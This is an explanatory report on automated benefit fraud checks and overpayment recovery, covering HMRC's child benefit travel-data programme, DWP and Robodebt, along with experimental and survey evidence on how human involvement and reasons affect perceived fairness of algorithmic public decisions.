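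The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how a fairly successful pilot went wrong when HMRC expanded it. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 other claimants while it made enquiries, and 61% of those enquiries found the claimant ineligible.

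HMRC could not get the experienced staff it wanted for the full programme, so it used temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. In each case it immediately suspended payments and sent a letter asking for evidence that the claimant lived in Britain. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

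A missed payment could therefore be a family's first sign of a problem. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland were especially likely to wrongly lose money, because the data showed only their outward flight. HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 (90%) of the 826 people it had contacted in Northern Ireland were eligible.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs in a letter that by 27 July HMRC had closed about 23,700 enquiries and found that 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 (39%) were not. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower count of more than 8,000 eligible people suspended without warning, and The Detail gave an earlier count of more than 17,000. Marks's 14,400 is probably the best guide to how many eligible claimants were affected,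 because HMRC suspended payments at the start of every enquiry.

Waiting for replies would have cost HMRC some money. If it paid 1,000 flagged families £100 a month each and 39% were ineligible, a month's delay would cost £39,000, part of which HMRC could recover later. Immediate suspension would withhold £61,000 from eligible families. HMRC backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped, but that did not help families with bills due in the meantime. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

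In autumn 2025 HMRC began restoring some payments automatically after checking payroll records. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. HMRC believes this is why a smaller share of matches were ineligible than in the pilot (38% against 54%, on the National Audit Office's estimate). If so, either the phone calls let some ineligible people keep the benefit, or the pilot's demand for documents had made some eligible people look ineligible. The totals do not show which explanation is right. The full programme also used five years of travel data instead of one, which may have produced weaker matches.

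HMRC restarted in March 2026, with the payroll check first again. Claimants now have a month to provide evidence before HMRC suspends payments, and another month afterwards, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. By late July HMRC had closed about 650 cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. That proportion could still change a lot. In the 2025 programme, it rose from 8% of cases closed by November to 41% of those closed by February, because HMRC confirmed many of the eligible claimants first.

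### Can silence prove an overpayment?

An agency that gets no reply might pause future payments, end the claim or demand back money already paid. Each needs a different justification, because a pause is easy to reverse, while a debt requires a finding about past months.

Pausing payments can be reasonable after the agency has tried more than one way to reach the claimant and has a real question about their current entitlement. The pause puts pressure on a claimant who is ignoring the question, and the agency can pay the arrears once they answer. Pausing because of the flag alone is much harder to defend. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes how DWP suspended some people's Universal Credit for months after flagging them as high risk, and one MP reported hearing from 29 affected constituents. DWP has since stopped doing this routinely. An agency might be justified in pausing payments without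 warning if it has strong evidence that a criminal is collecting them under a stolen identity, since a warning would mainly give the criminal time to withdraw the money.

Ending the claim is a more serious step, but claimants have a duty to help show that they still qualify. Under the 2013 regulations, DWP can end entitlement after a month if it has suspended the award and the claimant fails to supply the required evidence. The end date is normally the day payments stopped. Ending entitlement does not make the money paid before that day a debt. To recover that money, DWP has to change its earlier decision, and it needs grounds to think that decision was wrong.

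Silence is weak evidence of a past overpayment. In the earlier example, 850 of the 1,000 flagged claims were correct. Suppose that 30% of the people with correct claims do not reply, because they have moved, are ill or do not understand the message. People who were overpaid have more to hide, so suppose that 60% of them do not reply. The agency then hears nothing from 345 people, of whom 90 were overpaid. Silence has raised the probability of an overpayment from 15% to 26%, but an agency that treated it as proof would issue 255 false debts.

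Even with much better flags, silence would not prove that a claimant had been overpaid. If 600 of the 1,000 flagged claims contained an overpayment and people replied at the same rates, 360 of the 480 people who stayed silent would have been overpaid, so a quarter of the debts based on silence would still be false.

Agencies have a serious objection to never holding silence against a claimant, which is that a dishonest person would then do best by ignoring every message. Ending the claim does not deter someone who has already left the benefit, and collecting evidence from employers and banks costs money. An honest claimant who replies and admits a mistake would be worse off than a dishonest one who says nothing.

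An agency should count a claimant's silence as one piece of evidence only when it is confident that its question reached the claimant, the question concerns something the claimant would know and could easily answer, and other evidence already points to an overpayment. Suppose a bank confirms that an account holding £18,000 belongs to the claimant alone, and the claimant opens two messages asking about the money but does not reply. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the money is the claimant's, because the bank's evidence supports that conclusion and nobody has offered another explanation.

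British law takes a similar approach. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords, then the highest court, described benefit decisions as a cooperative process. The department has to ask the right questions, and claimants have to supply the information they can. If the department can get the information more easily, it should do so itself, whereas under Robodebt the Australian department left claimants to get information that it could have obtained more easily.

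The hardest case is when only the claimant has the information. If a reviewer suspects that someone received cash rent from a lodger, there may be no employer or bank record of it. The agency can end the claim if the claimant refuses to answer, but a suspicion and an unanswered letter do not establish how much rent the lodger paid or in which months. The agency could ask the lodger. If that fails, it should not set a debt for past payments, even though some people will keep money they should not have received. If it has good evidence of an overpayment but not of the exact amount, it could estimate the amount from that evidence and correct the estimate if the claimant later replies.

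Late replies changed some of HMRC's decisions. The number of people it had found ineligible for child benefit fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, as some asked it to reconsider and supplied more evidence. Marks's figures do not separate people HMRC had shown to be living abroad from people who had not proved they lived in Britain. The difference matters because HMRC considers recovering past payments from both groups.

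### When recovery should begin

Before making a debt final, an agency could send the claimant its proposed finding and calculation and ask for corrections. The claimant in the earlier notice might not have known that the £60 of travel costs mattered until the agency counted it as pay. This second contact would add a few weeks but let the reviewer correct the sum while the file was still open. It is also a good time to ask what the claimant can afford to repay, instead of waiting for them to report hardship after the first deduction.

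The agency should then wait to recover the debt until the time for a challenge has passed or it has answered the challenge. DWP has not always waited, even when it knew that a debt might be wrong. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for Social Security and Disability* (2026) summarises a letter in which MPs criticised DWP for continuing to collect Carer's Allowance debts based on discredited guidance while the people affected waited for a reassessment. The MPs also asked whether it was worth pursuing debts that DWP later cancelled.

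Some people would challenge a correct debt only to delay paying it. If they are still on benefit, the delay would barely affect the agency. At the maximum deduction of £63.74 a month given earlier, a £400 debt takes seven months to recover, and a month's pause would make it eight. Former claimants are harder to collect from, so the agency could set itself a firm deadline to answer each challenge, so that a weak one can't delay repayment indefinitely.

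## Do people judge decisions fairer when a human takes part?

In most experiments, people rate public decisions as somewhat fairer when a person takes part than when a computer decides alone. The size of the difference depends on what the person does, and some experiments found no difference. Giving specific reasons for a decision can raise ratings more than having an official sign it. None of the experiments described here asked about a benefit overpayment, but one tested a similar case, in which an official decided whether to act on a computer's flag.

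### What makes a process seem fair

Perceived procedural fairness is how fair people judge a decision process to be, apart from whether they like the result. Psychologists have found that four things matter in particular: a chance for people to give their side, known as voice, and a decision-maker who is neutral, treats them with respect and whom they trust to try to do the right thing.

A benefits officer who phones a claimant about £8,000 in a bank account can listen, be polite and take account of an illness that explains a late reply. A website can also accept an explanation, but the claimant may doubt that anyone will consider it. It is harder to predict whether people will see an algorithm as neutral. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, point out that people may see an algorithm as free of personal bias or as discriminatory, and may feel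 that a program treats them as a mere data point.

People could value a fair process because they expect it to produce more accurate decisions, or because the way officials treat them shows whether society respects them. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than an official, someone who cares only about accuracy should prefer the algorithm, but someone who cares about respect might still prefer the official.

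These judgements matter to governments in practice because people who consider a process fair are more likely to accept its decisions and obey the law. An agency recovering overpayments might therefore get more replies and face fewer disputes.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about public decisions on where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to place refugees. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements, which stayed the same in all three scenarios.

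In the first arrangement, a person analysed the case and decided without an algorithm. In the second, an algorithm made a prediction, but a person always analysed the case before deciding. In the third, a person made the final decision but usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analysed the case. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7 without learning the result of any case.

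| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Person who always analyses the case, with an algorithm's help | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

On average, participants preferred a closely involved person helped by an algorithm to a person alone. The preference was clear for policing and refugee placement, but for schools it was small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm alone scored lowest, though its average was still above the middle of the scale. The largest difference between the averages, 0.56 points, is only about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.

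When the person mostly deferred to the algorithm, the average rating was almost the same as when a person decided alone. The researchers conclude that people will accept some delegation to a machine. For school admissions, however, participants rated officials who mostly deferred to the algorithm 0.29 points lower than officials who decided alone, a statistically significant difference.

Participants also expected decisions to be most accurate when a person worked closely with an algorithm, which explained much of their preference for that arrangement over a person alone. They expected an algorithm alone to be about as accurate as a person alone but still considered it less fair, which suggests that doubts about accuracy were not the main reason they disliked full automation. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the ratings, since participants may have called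 a process accurate partly because it already seemed fair.

The sample was also unlike the population of benefit claimants. 63% of participants were men, and more than three-quarters had a degree.

### What a signature adds, and what reasons add

A claimant usually learns about a decision from a letter. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested decision letters on 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. The letters answered requests for a daycare place, a place on a master's course and a refugee's transfer to another city. Some were signed by an official, while others were unsigned and began by stating that the decision was entirely automated.

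The researchers also varied the reasons in the letters. The table describes the versions for a mother who did not get a daycare place. It shows how much each type of reason raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons. These figures cover all three scenarios and are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, or sums of those estimates. The last column shows the human–AI fairness gap, which is the difference in how fair people think the same decision is when a person makes it and when a machine does.

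| Type of reason | What the daycare letter said | Increase, signed letter | Increase, automated letter | Human–AI fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the refusal | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | The city followed the applicable regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | The general rule, and that an offer might have been possible at centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
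| Cause | The general rule, and that the chosen centres had no places | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Individualised reasons, the last two types in the table, made both kinds of letter seem fairer, but had a larger effect on the automated letters. They reduced the fairness gap between the two kinds to between a third and two-fifths of what it was without reasons. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant in the university and refugee scenarios, but was still 0.26 to 0.36 points in the daycare scenario.

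In this experiment, an automated letter that gave the specific cause scored about 0.6 points higher on perceived fairness than a signed letter with no reasons. This suggests that explaining the decision would improve perceived fairness more than adding an official's name.

The "cause" version is closest to the individualised overpayment notice shown earlier. Telling claimants what would have changed the result is less useful for a debt, because they can't change their past earnings. It could still help them notice that the agency had relied on a wrong fact.

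The letters dealt with simple decisions that a sentence or two could explain. The researchers caution that giving reasons might have a different effect in complex or contested cases, and a debt calculated over 18 months can be both complex and contested. Length may also matter. The general rule for university admissions was much longer than the others, and participants rated it as less fair than the empty statement about regulations when an official had signed the letter. The researchers suggest information overload as one possible explanation.

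The ratings combine two questions, one about whether the decision was fair and one about whether the applicant had been treated appropriately. People who gave a high score on one usually did so on the other, so it is hard to tell from the experiment whether reasons changed their view of the process or of the result. The published version is Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*.

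### A loan decision where oversight made no difference

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Delft University of Technology, 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had been rejected. The researchers varied whether an employee oversaw the algorithm, whether the bank explained the rejection, whether Kim could contest it, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

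Explanations had a large effect on whether participants thought Kim had received fair information. The right to contest the decision clearly improved ratings of the process. Human oversight had no detectable effect on those ratings, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. The researchers found no sign that oversight mattered more for a home loan than for a holiday loan.

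The kind of oversight probably helps explain this result. The bank employee checked an application only if the algorithm had low confidence in its own prediction, so participants could not know whether anyone had checked Kim's. Oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. This finding came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, but it makes sense if participants thought a person might treat some applicants differently.

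Kim could contest the rejection either by objecting and sending more information to the same system, or by asking a new person to decide again on the existing information. The two options were about equally effective overall, though in another exploratory analysis participants considered the new person more ethical. Even with a right to contest, participants did not think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating for voice was −1.84 without that right, −0.81 with an objection to the same system and −0.65 with a new human decision. Letting claimants appeal a debt may therefore be a poor substitute for asking them beforehand.

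The participants' comments show why more human involvement does not necessarily seem fairer. Seventy-five of the 267 wanted more human involvement, including some whose scenario already had oversight. But 47 valued the speed of an automated process, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias.

### An official who decides whether to act on a flag

Of these experiments, a later Delft study has the scenario most like a flagged overpayment. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) based its scenario on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding homes illegally let to tourists.

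The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Nearly all judged the decision-maker's ability partly by whether a person was involved, and most said that combining a person with an AI system offered the strengths of both. The interviewees also wanted evidence, and one argued that a small flat and a neighbour's complaint would not prove illegal letting. Twenty of the 21 cared about the basis for the decision and wanted the city to explain which rule the owner had broken and how.

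The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 other people. Half read that an AI system flagged a reported property and a civil servant assessed the flag before deciding whether to send the owner a warning. The others read that the AI system's decision led to a warning letter without a civil servant's judgement. The researchers also varied whether the system calculated a probability or applied fixed rules, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

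Having a civil servant decide made a large difference to how participants judged the decision-maker, accounting for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability and 18% in perceived benevolence. In exploratory analyses, participants also saw more integrity in the process when a civil servant decided, and rated it about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect on their own, although the interviewees had considered both important.

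Participants did not see the civil servant as kind, however. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for benevolence was −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one. In this experiment, the perceived fairness of the process depended more on ability and integrity than on benevolence. If people judge benefit reviewers the same way, checking the evidence properly may improve perceived fairness more than a friendlier tone would.

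The comparison with overpayments is imperfect. A property owner who receives a first warning has lost no money, whereas a benefit claimant may face deductions from the income they live on. Participants may also have had less sympathy for landlords than they would have for claimants.

### Why the results conflict

One reason is that "human involvement" means different things in different experiments. The table compares ratings on seven-point scales, although the researchers asked different questions.

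| Decision | What the person did | Fairness rating compared with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Policing, schools and refugees | Always analysed the case, with an algorithm's help | 0.56 higher |
| Policing, schools and refugees | Decided alone | 0.25 higher |
| Policing, schools and refugees | Usually relied on the algorithm | 0.20 higher |
| Daycare, university and refugee letters without reasons | Signed the letter | 0.58 higher |
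| Rejected loan | Checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence | No difference found |
| Illegal holiday letting | Assessed the flag and decided | About 1.25 higher |

The Delft researchers attribute the difference between their two results partly to the person's role. In the loan scenario, the algorithm was in charge and the employee was a backup, while in the rental scenario, the civil servant was in charge and the algorithm gave advice. The two studies also differed in subject and questions, so the comparison does not prove that the role caused the difference.

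A signature surprisingly made a bigger difference than a full analysis by a person deciding alone. The unsigned letters drew attention to the computer by saying that the decision was entirely automated, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of that statement rather than confidence in the official who signed the other letters. The studies also used participants from different countries, and the daycare letter refused a request, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about a process with no known result.

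#### The task and the officials

People's opinion of the officials also matters. In the policing scenario, participants rated a human officer 4.51 and an algorithm 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that publicity about police abuses had reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local police. A claimant who expects benefits staff to be prejudiced might likewise prefer a computer.

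Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered people fairer for complex tasks that are hard to measure, and algorithms fairer for simpler ones. Overpayment cases include both simple tasks, such as subtracting one month's entitlement from another, and complex ones, such as deciding whether two people live together as a couple. People might therefore accept a computer for the calculation and still want a person to establish the facts.

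*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) found that attitudes to public-sector automation vary with its purpose. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to much of the public. They asked about three invented systems and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4.

| System | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
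|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting jobseekers into groups for training and support | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Scoring children's risk of harm, with a high score triggering a visit or interview | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Using facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and question | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The jobseeker system is the closest of these to benefits administration, and it was the least popular in all three countries. The survey did not include a human decision as an option, so it does not show whether people would have preferred one. Only 15% to 17% of the people invited took part, and the differences between countries were small. Respondents with more trust in public institutions tended to favour automation less. The study does not establish why, but people who already trust officials may see less reason to replace them.

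The results for facial recognition give reason for caution about surveys of the general public. The researchers described a system with a fairly high rate of false matches, yet average support was above the midpoint in every country. They suggest that better-educated respondents may have liked it more because they did not expect the police to stop them wrongly. People who have never claimed benefits could be similarly unworried by automated fraud checks.

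Evidence is also mixed on whether the stakes affect how fair people consider automated decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a Dutch survey experiment by Araujo and colleagues in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe. The Delft loan experiment found no such pattern, but it compared a home loan with a holiday loan, and the stakes of both may be too low for the result to apply to decisions that can lead to a criminal charge or the loss of someone's only income.

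#### The result

People also tend to call a process fair when it gives them what they want. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) showed how strong this tendency is with an experiment on 929 people in Germany. Participants asked an AI system for a kindergarten place, an allotment garden, a work schedule and a set of work tasks. They entered their preferences and waited while the system appeared to consider other people's requests. In fact, the researchers had randomly chosen two of each participant's four requests to succeed.

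The result of the decision influenced participants' ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance the most. A favourable result made the process seem fairer, even though the system worked the same way whatever the result. Participants also gave higher ratings for tasks they considered mechanical.

Explaining how the system worked made no difference, whether participants received a short summary or a technical account with a diagram. The short summary listed the factors the system considered but did not explain why a particular person had lost. This may account for the apparent conflict with Henning and Langenbach, who found that general rules had a much weaker effect than individualised reasons. A benefits agency should therefore not expect a leaflet about its algorithm to have the same effect as a specific explanation of a debt.

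Because results influence people's ratings, an agency's own satisfaction surveys are difficult to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged claims, reviewers who wrongly confirmed the flags on 30% of the correct claims issued 390 debts, true or false. Those who wrongly confirmed 5% issued about 178. Suppose that people rate the process at 3 out of 7 if they receive a debt and 5.5 if they do not. The average rating would rise from about 4.5 to 5.1 if the agency switched to the more accurate reviewers, even though nobody's view of human involvement had changed. It would rise further if reviewers rejected every flag, including the 150 correct ones.

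#### Imagined decisions

All these experiments used imagined decisions. The loan study described somebody else's application so that participants would not judge the process by their own success, but this also removed the anger or fear that a real claimant might feel. Participants in Esch and colleagues' study made their own requests, but they knew that they would not really gain or lose an allotment.

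Participants in these experiments may read that an official will analyse every case, but they do not have to wait months for an answer or repeat their story to several members of staff. They also miss some benefits of human contact, because they cannot ring the official and explain. People could therefore rate real review higher or lower than the experiments suggest.

Comparing two options can also create a preference people would not otherwise express, and claimants normally experience only one process. The Delft researchers point out that, for complex tasks in Nagtegaal's study, participants preferred a person working with an algorithm to a person alone only when they saw the two side by side.

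### What could apply to overpayments

Individualised reasons make decisions seem fairer whoever makes them, and this is probably the finding that applies best to overpayment decisions. Henning and Langenbach found this effect in a large sample and in most of their comparisons, and the Delft landlords asked for much the same kind of explanation. A debt letter also resembles the letters in the experiment, because in both cases someone receives bad news from a public body and has to judge it from the letter.

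People would probably also accept an algorithm's help if a person still examined the case. In every setting, the Americans in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment rated this combination at least as highly as a person alone. An agency would then not need to hide or abandon its data matching to seem fair.

The size of these effects is much less certain. Being refused a daycare place is disappointing, but a claimant who gets an overpayment notice has to repay money they may already have spent, and the notice can imply that they were dishonest. Being accused might make claimants care more about being respected and heard than people did in the experiments. Or the size of the debt might matter so much that they hardly notice who decided it. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the wording of real notices, provided that every claimant still received the facts and appeal rights they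 were owed.

### Could a token human make an unfair process look fair?

Several results suggest that an agency could improve its image by adding a person who doesn't change any decisions, if people give credit for human involvement without knowing how much the person does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that the official would usually rely on the algorithm, yet the average rating was close to that for a person deciding alone. In the German experiment, the only evidence people saw of the official's involvement was a signature.

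Langenbach found a stronger version of the effect in a later experiment on courts. According to the Dutch law journal NJB, participants rated a court run entirely by an algorithm as less fair than a human court, but even a brief review by a human judge eliminated the gap. The gap was smaller among Black than white participants. NJB's summary also raises the concern that nominal oversight could make unfair algorithmic procedures seem legitimate.

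Empty reasons can also make decisions seem fairer. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, merely stating that a decision followed the applicable regulations raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The same statement would have been false in Robodebt's notices.

The evidence does not show that just any human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. Occasional checks by a bank employee did not make people judge the loan process fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also rated officials who always analysed the case 0.36 points higher than officials who usually deferred. People can therefore tell the difference when it is described to them, but real notices seldom describe it. The statement "A benefits officer made this decision" could be true whether the officer spent three hours checking payslips or approved 200 debts that day.

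If a careful team of reviewers and a careless one sent identical letters signed by an official, claimants could not tell from the letter which team had handled their case. They could rate the letters the same even if the careless team had issued six times as many false debts.

If an official's signature makes a decision seem fairer, it could also make false debts harder to correct. People are more willing to accept a decision when they think the process was fair. This is useful to everyone if the debt is real, but if the debt is false, it may lead someone to pay instead of appealing.

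Public opinion still matters despite this objection. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study disliked full automation even though they thought it was about as accurate as a person, and it is legitimate to want a person to consider your case. But people can give an agency credit for real review only if they know whether it happened. An agency could tell claimants what the reviewer checked. It could also publish how long reviews take and how many debts other staff find to be false when they reinvestigate them.

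## What do benefit claimants themselves count as fair?

Claimants are a little warier of AI than other people, and they judge a benefits agency mainly by whether it listens to them and takes account of their situation. Their views need to be studied separately because they are the people charged with false debts, and others tend to misjudge what they want. The researchers discussed below asked claimants about speed, mistakes, discretion and how officials treat people, but not about who should decide a flagged overpayment.

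### Faster decisions or fewer mistakes

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online studies with a total of 3,249 people. The first had 987 participants who matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 20% of them were claimants. Participants compared a public servant who took eight weeks to handle a benefit application with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error rate on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

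In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain made similar choices about Universal Credit, which 48% of them were claiming. Here the public servant took four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster. In both studies, some participants answered for themselves and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

| Result | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
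| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

The wait was eight weeks for the Americans and four for the British, so people in the two countries made almost the same trade-off in proportion to the wait. On average, claimants were less willing to use the AI at every combination of speed and accuracy.

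The gap between claimants and non-claimants is small, at 5.9 points on a 100-point scale, and answers varied so widely that many claimants must have liked the AI more than the typical non-claimant did. A poll of the whole population would barely show this gap. If claimants are 20% of the sample, their lower ratings reduce the overall average by only 1.2 points, so an agency that followed the average would in effect be following non-claimants' views.

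Non-claimants were more willing to use the AI than real claimants were, even when they imagined applying themselves. People may be more cautious when their own money is at stake, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference between claimants thinking about their own application and non-claimants thinking about somebody else's. In the American study, non-claimants who imagined applying gave about the same answers as those who were thinking of a stranger.

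The British participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60p. This was a weak incentive to guess carefully, but claimants guessed well with the same bonus on offer. Non-claimants guessed no better if they knew a claimant, had claimed another benefit in the past or expected to claim soon.

To test whether a right of appeal would reassure people, the researchers also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. Participants believed this, but any increase in their willingness to let the AI decide was small enough to be due to chance. The Max Planck Society's public summary, *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), nevertheless says the option slightly increased trust. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly in favour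 of the human.

In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. They learned that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants. Claimants cared nearly as much about false rejections as non-claimants did, but only about half as much about speed. To shorten the wait by four days, claimants would have let the rate of false rejections rise from 30% to about 30.6%, and non-claimants to about 30.9%. When non-claimants tried to choose as a claimant would, they overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants do not recognise.

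These studies were about applications, where a quick decision gets money to an eligible person sooner. A quick overpayment decision mostly benefits the agency, so claimants would probably accept even fewer mistakes in return for speed, except those whose payments the agency had stopped while it investigated.

### Treated "like a human"

The Administrative Fairness Lab's *Procedural Legitimacy Logics within the Digital Welfare State* (2024) gives a better idea of what those other priorities could be. Researchers interviewed 50 people about Universal Credit in 2023, but only 19 were claimants. The others were 19 welfare advisers and 12 senior DWP officials. The officials mostly said the service should be clear, quick and easy to use. The advisers cared most about whether people received what the law entitled them to, and one wanted each decision to set out the result, the reason and the facts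 DWP had relied on.

Claimants described fairness in terms of their relationship with officials. They wanted officials to treat them "like a human" and not as "just a number", which meant listening, writing politely and showing some sympathy. They also wanted officials to keep promises, give consistent advice and correct their own mistakes. Some resented a double standard in which DWP was quick to take money after a missed appointment but said little about its own errors. One claimant complained of having to spend "time out of my day to fix your mistake". That resentment could be stronger over an overpayment, since Universal Credit claimants must normally repay money even when DWP caused the error.

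These claimants saw a quick answer as part of being treated with respect, because waiting weeks made them feel unimportant. A slow, careful review may therefore not seem respectful if the claimant hears nothing in the meantime.

The researchers recruited claimants through social media, mainly Facebook, so the interviews leave out people who are not online. They then used the interviews to design a survey of 1,514 people who were claiming Universal Credit or had done so in the past year (Tomlinson, Cichocka and colleagues, 2024, *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*). Respondents rated 25 statements about five qualities of the system. They also rated ten statements about whether they trusted it, accepted its decisions and considered it fair. The weights in the table show how strongly each quality predicted that overall judgement when the other four stayed the same.

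| Quality | What it means | Statements | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualised treatment | Officials and processes listen, understand the person's situation and try to accommodate it | 10 | 0.37 |
| Efficiency | Officials are easy to reach and reply promptly | 6 | 0.23 |
| Dignity | Officials are respectful and kind | 3 | 0.18 |
| Neutrality | The rules apply consistently, whatever the person's background | 2 | 0.18 |
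| Usability | It is clear how to claim and report changes | 4 | 0.09 |

If two claimants gave the same ratings on the other four qualities, but one rated individualised treatment a point higher, the model would predict an overall judgement 0.37 points higher for that person. Together, the five qualities accounted for 72% of the variation in these judgements. All five predicted people's judgements whether or not DWP had reduced their payments through a deduction or sanction, and whether or not they thought they were receiving the right benefits.

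The ranking is less certain than the weights make it look. The researchers point out that they used the most statements to measure individualised treatment, which may have made that measure more accurate and increased its weight. The survey also cannot show cause and effect. Someone who is content with Universal Credit may rate officials highly on everything, so listening to claimants more might improve their overall judgement by less than the model predicts.

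### Discretion, consistency and the result

Listening to individuals can conflict with treating everyone alike. Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, asked 2,093 current or former claimants to choose between the two. They described Sarah, a claimant who had missed an appointment with her work coach, the official who supervises her search for work. In both versions, the coach listened to her explanation. In one, the coach then sanctioned her, saying the rule left no discretion and applied to everyone. In the other, the coach used discretion and let her off, although other claimants in similar circumstances had been sanctioned.

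Of the respondents, 68% found discretion more acceptable and 32% consistency. But the discretionary decision was also the lenient one, so some people may simply have wanted Sarah to keep her money. To separate support for discretion from support for leniency, the researchers could have added a version in which the standard rule let Sarah off and the coach used discretion to punish her. Fewer claimants would probably have chosen discretion in that version.

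Both versions also involved a person who listened, so the question cannot show whether claimants prefer a person to a computer. It does suggest that many are unhappy with an official who hears them out and then says nothing can be done.

For a second question, respondents imagined that they had reported a change in their circumstances. DWP could either deal with it within 24 hours, with a moderate chance of getting their payment wrong, or take a month, with a very low chance of error. Of the respondents, 56% found the slower process more acceptable and 44% the faster one. DWP's *Perceptions of the Department for Work and Pensions*, which reports a survey from May and June 2025, also found that both DWP customers and the general public wanted the department to put accuracy ahead of speed.

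The 44% might have been lower if Tomlinson and colleagues had explained what a mistake could lead to. They did not say whether the error would be an underpayment or an overpayment. A claimant who chose the quick answer and was overpaid could have to repay the money months later.

### People who received Robodebt notices

A parliamentary committee heard from people with Robodebt notices in 2017, while the scheme was still running. Their accounts in the Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink* mostly describe failing to reach anyone who would listen or could help. Michelle, who is deaf, went to an office with a support worker to query a debt, and staff told her to telephone. When she complained about a letter on another occasion, staff ordered her to leave, which made her feel she had done something wrong. Tom, a retired accountant, called the department's explanation of his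 debt "pure kafka". Another person rang one number 16 times in an hour and it was engaged every time, then spent more than three hours on hold on a second line.

The department, by contrast, reported an average wait of 40 seconds on its compliance phone line. IsCentrelinkDown, a group that tested the phone lines, said the department restarted its count of the waiting time whenever it transferred a call. The group also found that 27% of its test calls to the number on the debt letters went unanswered.

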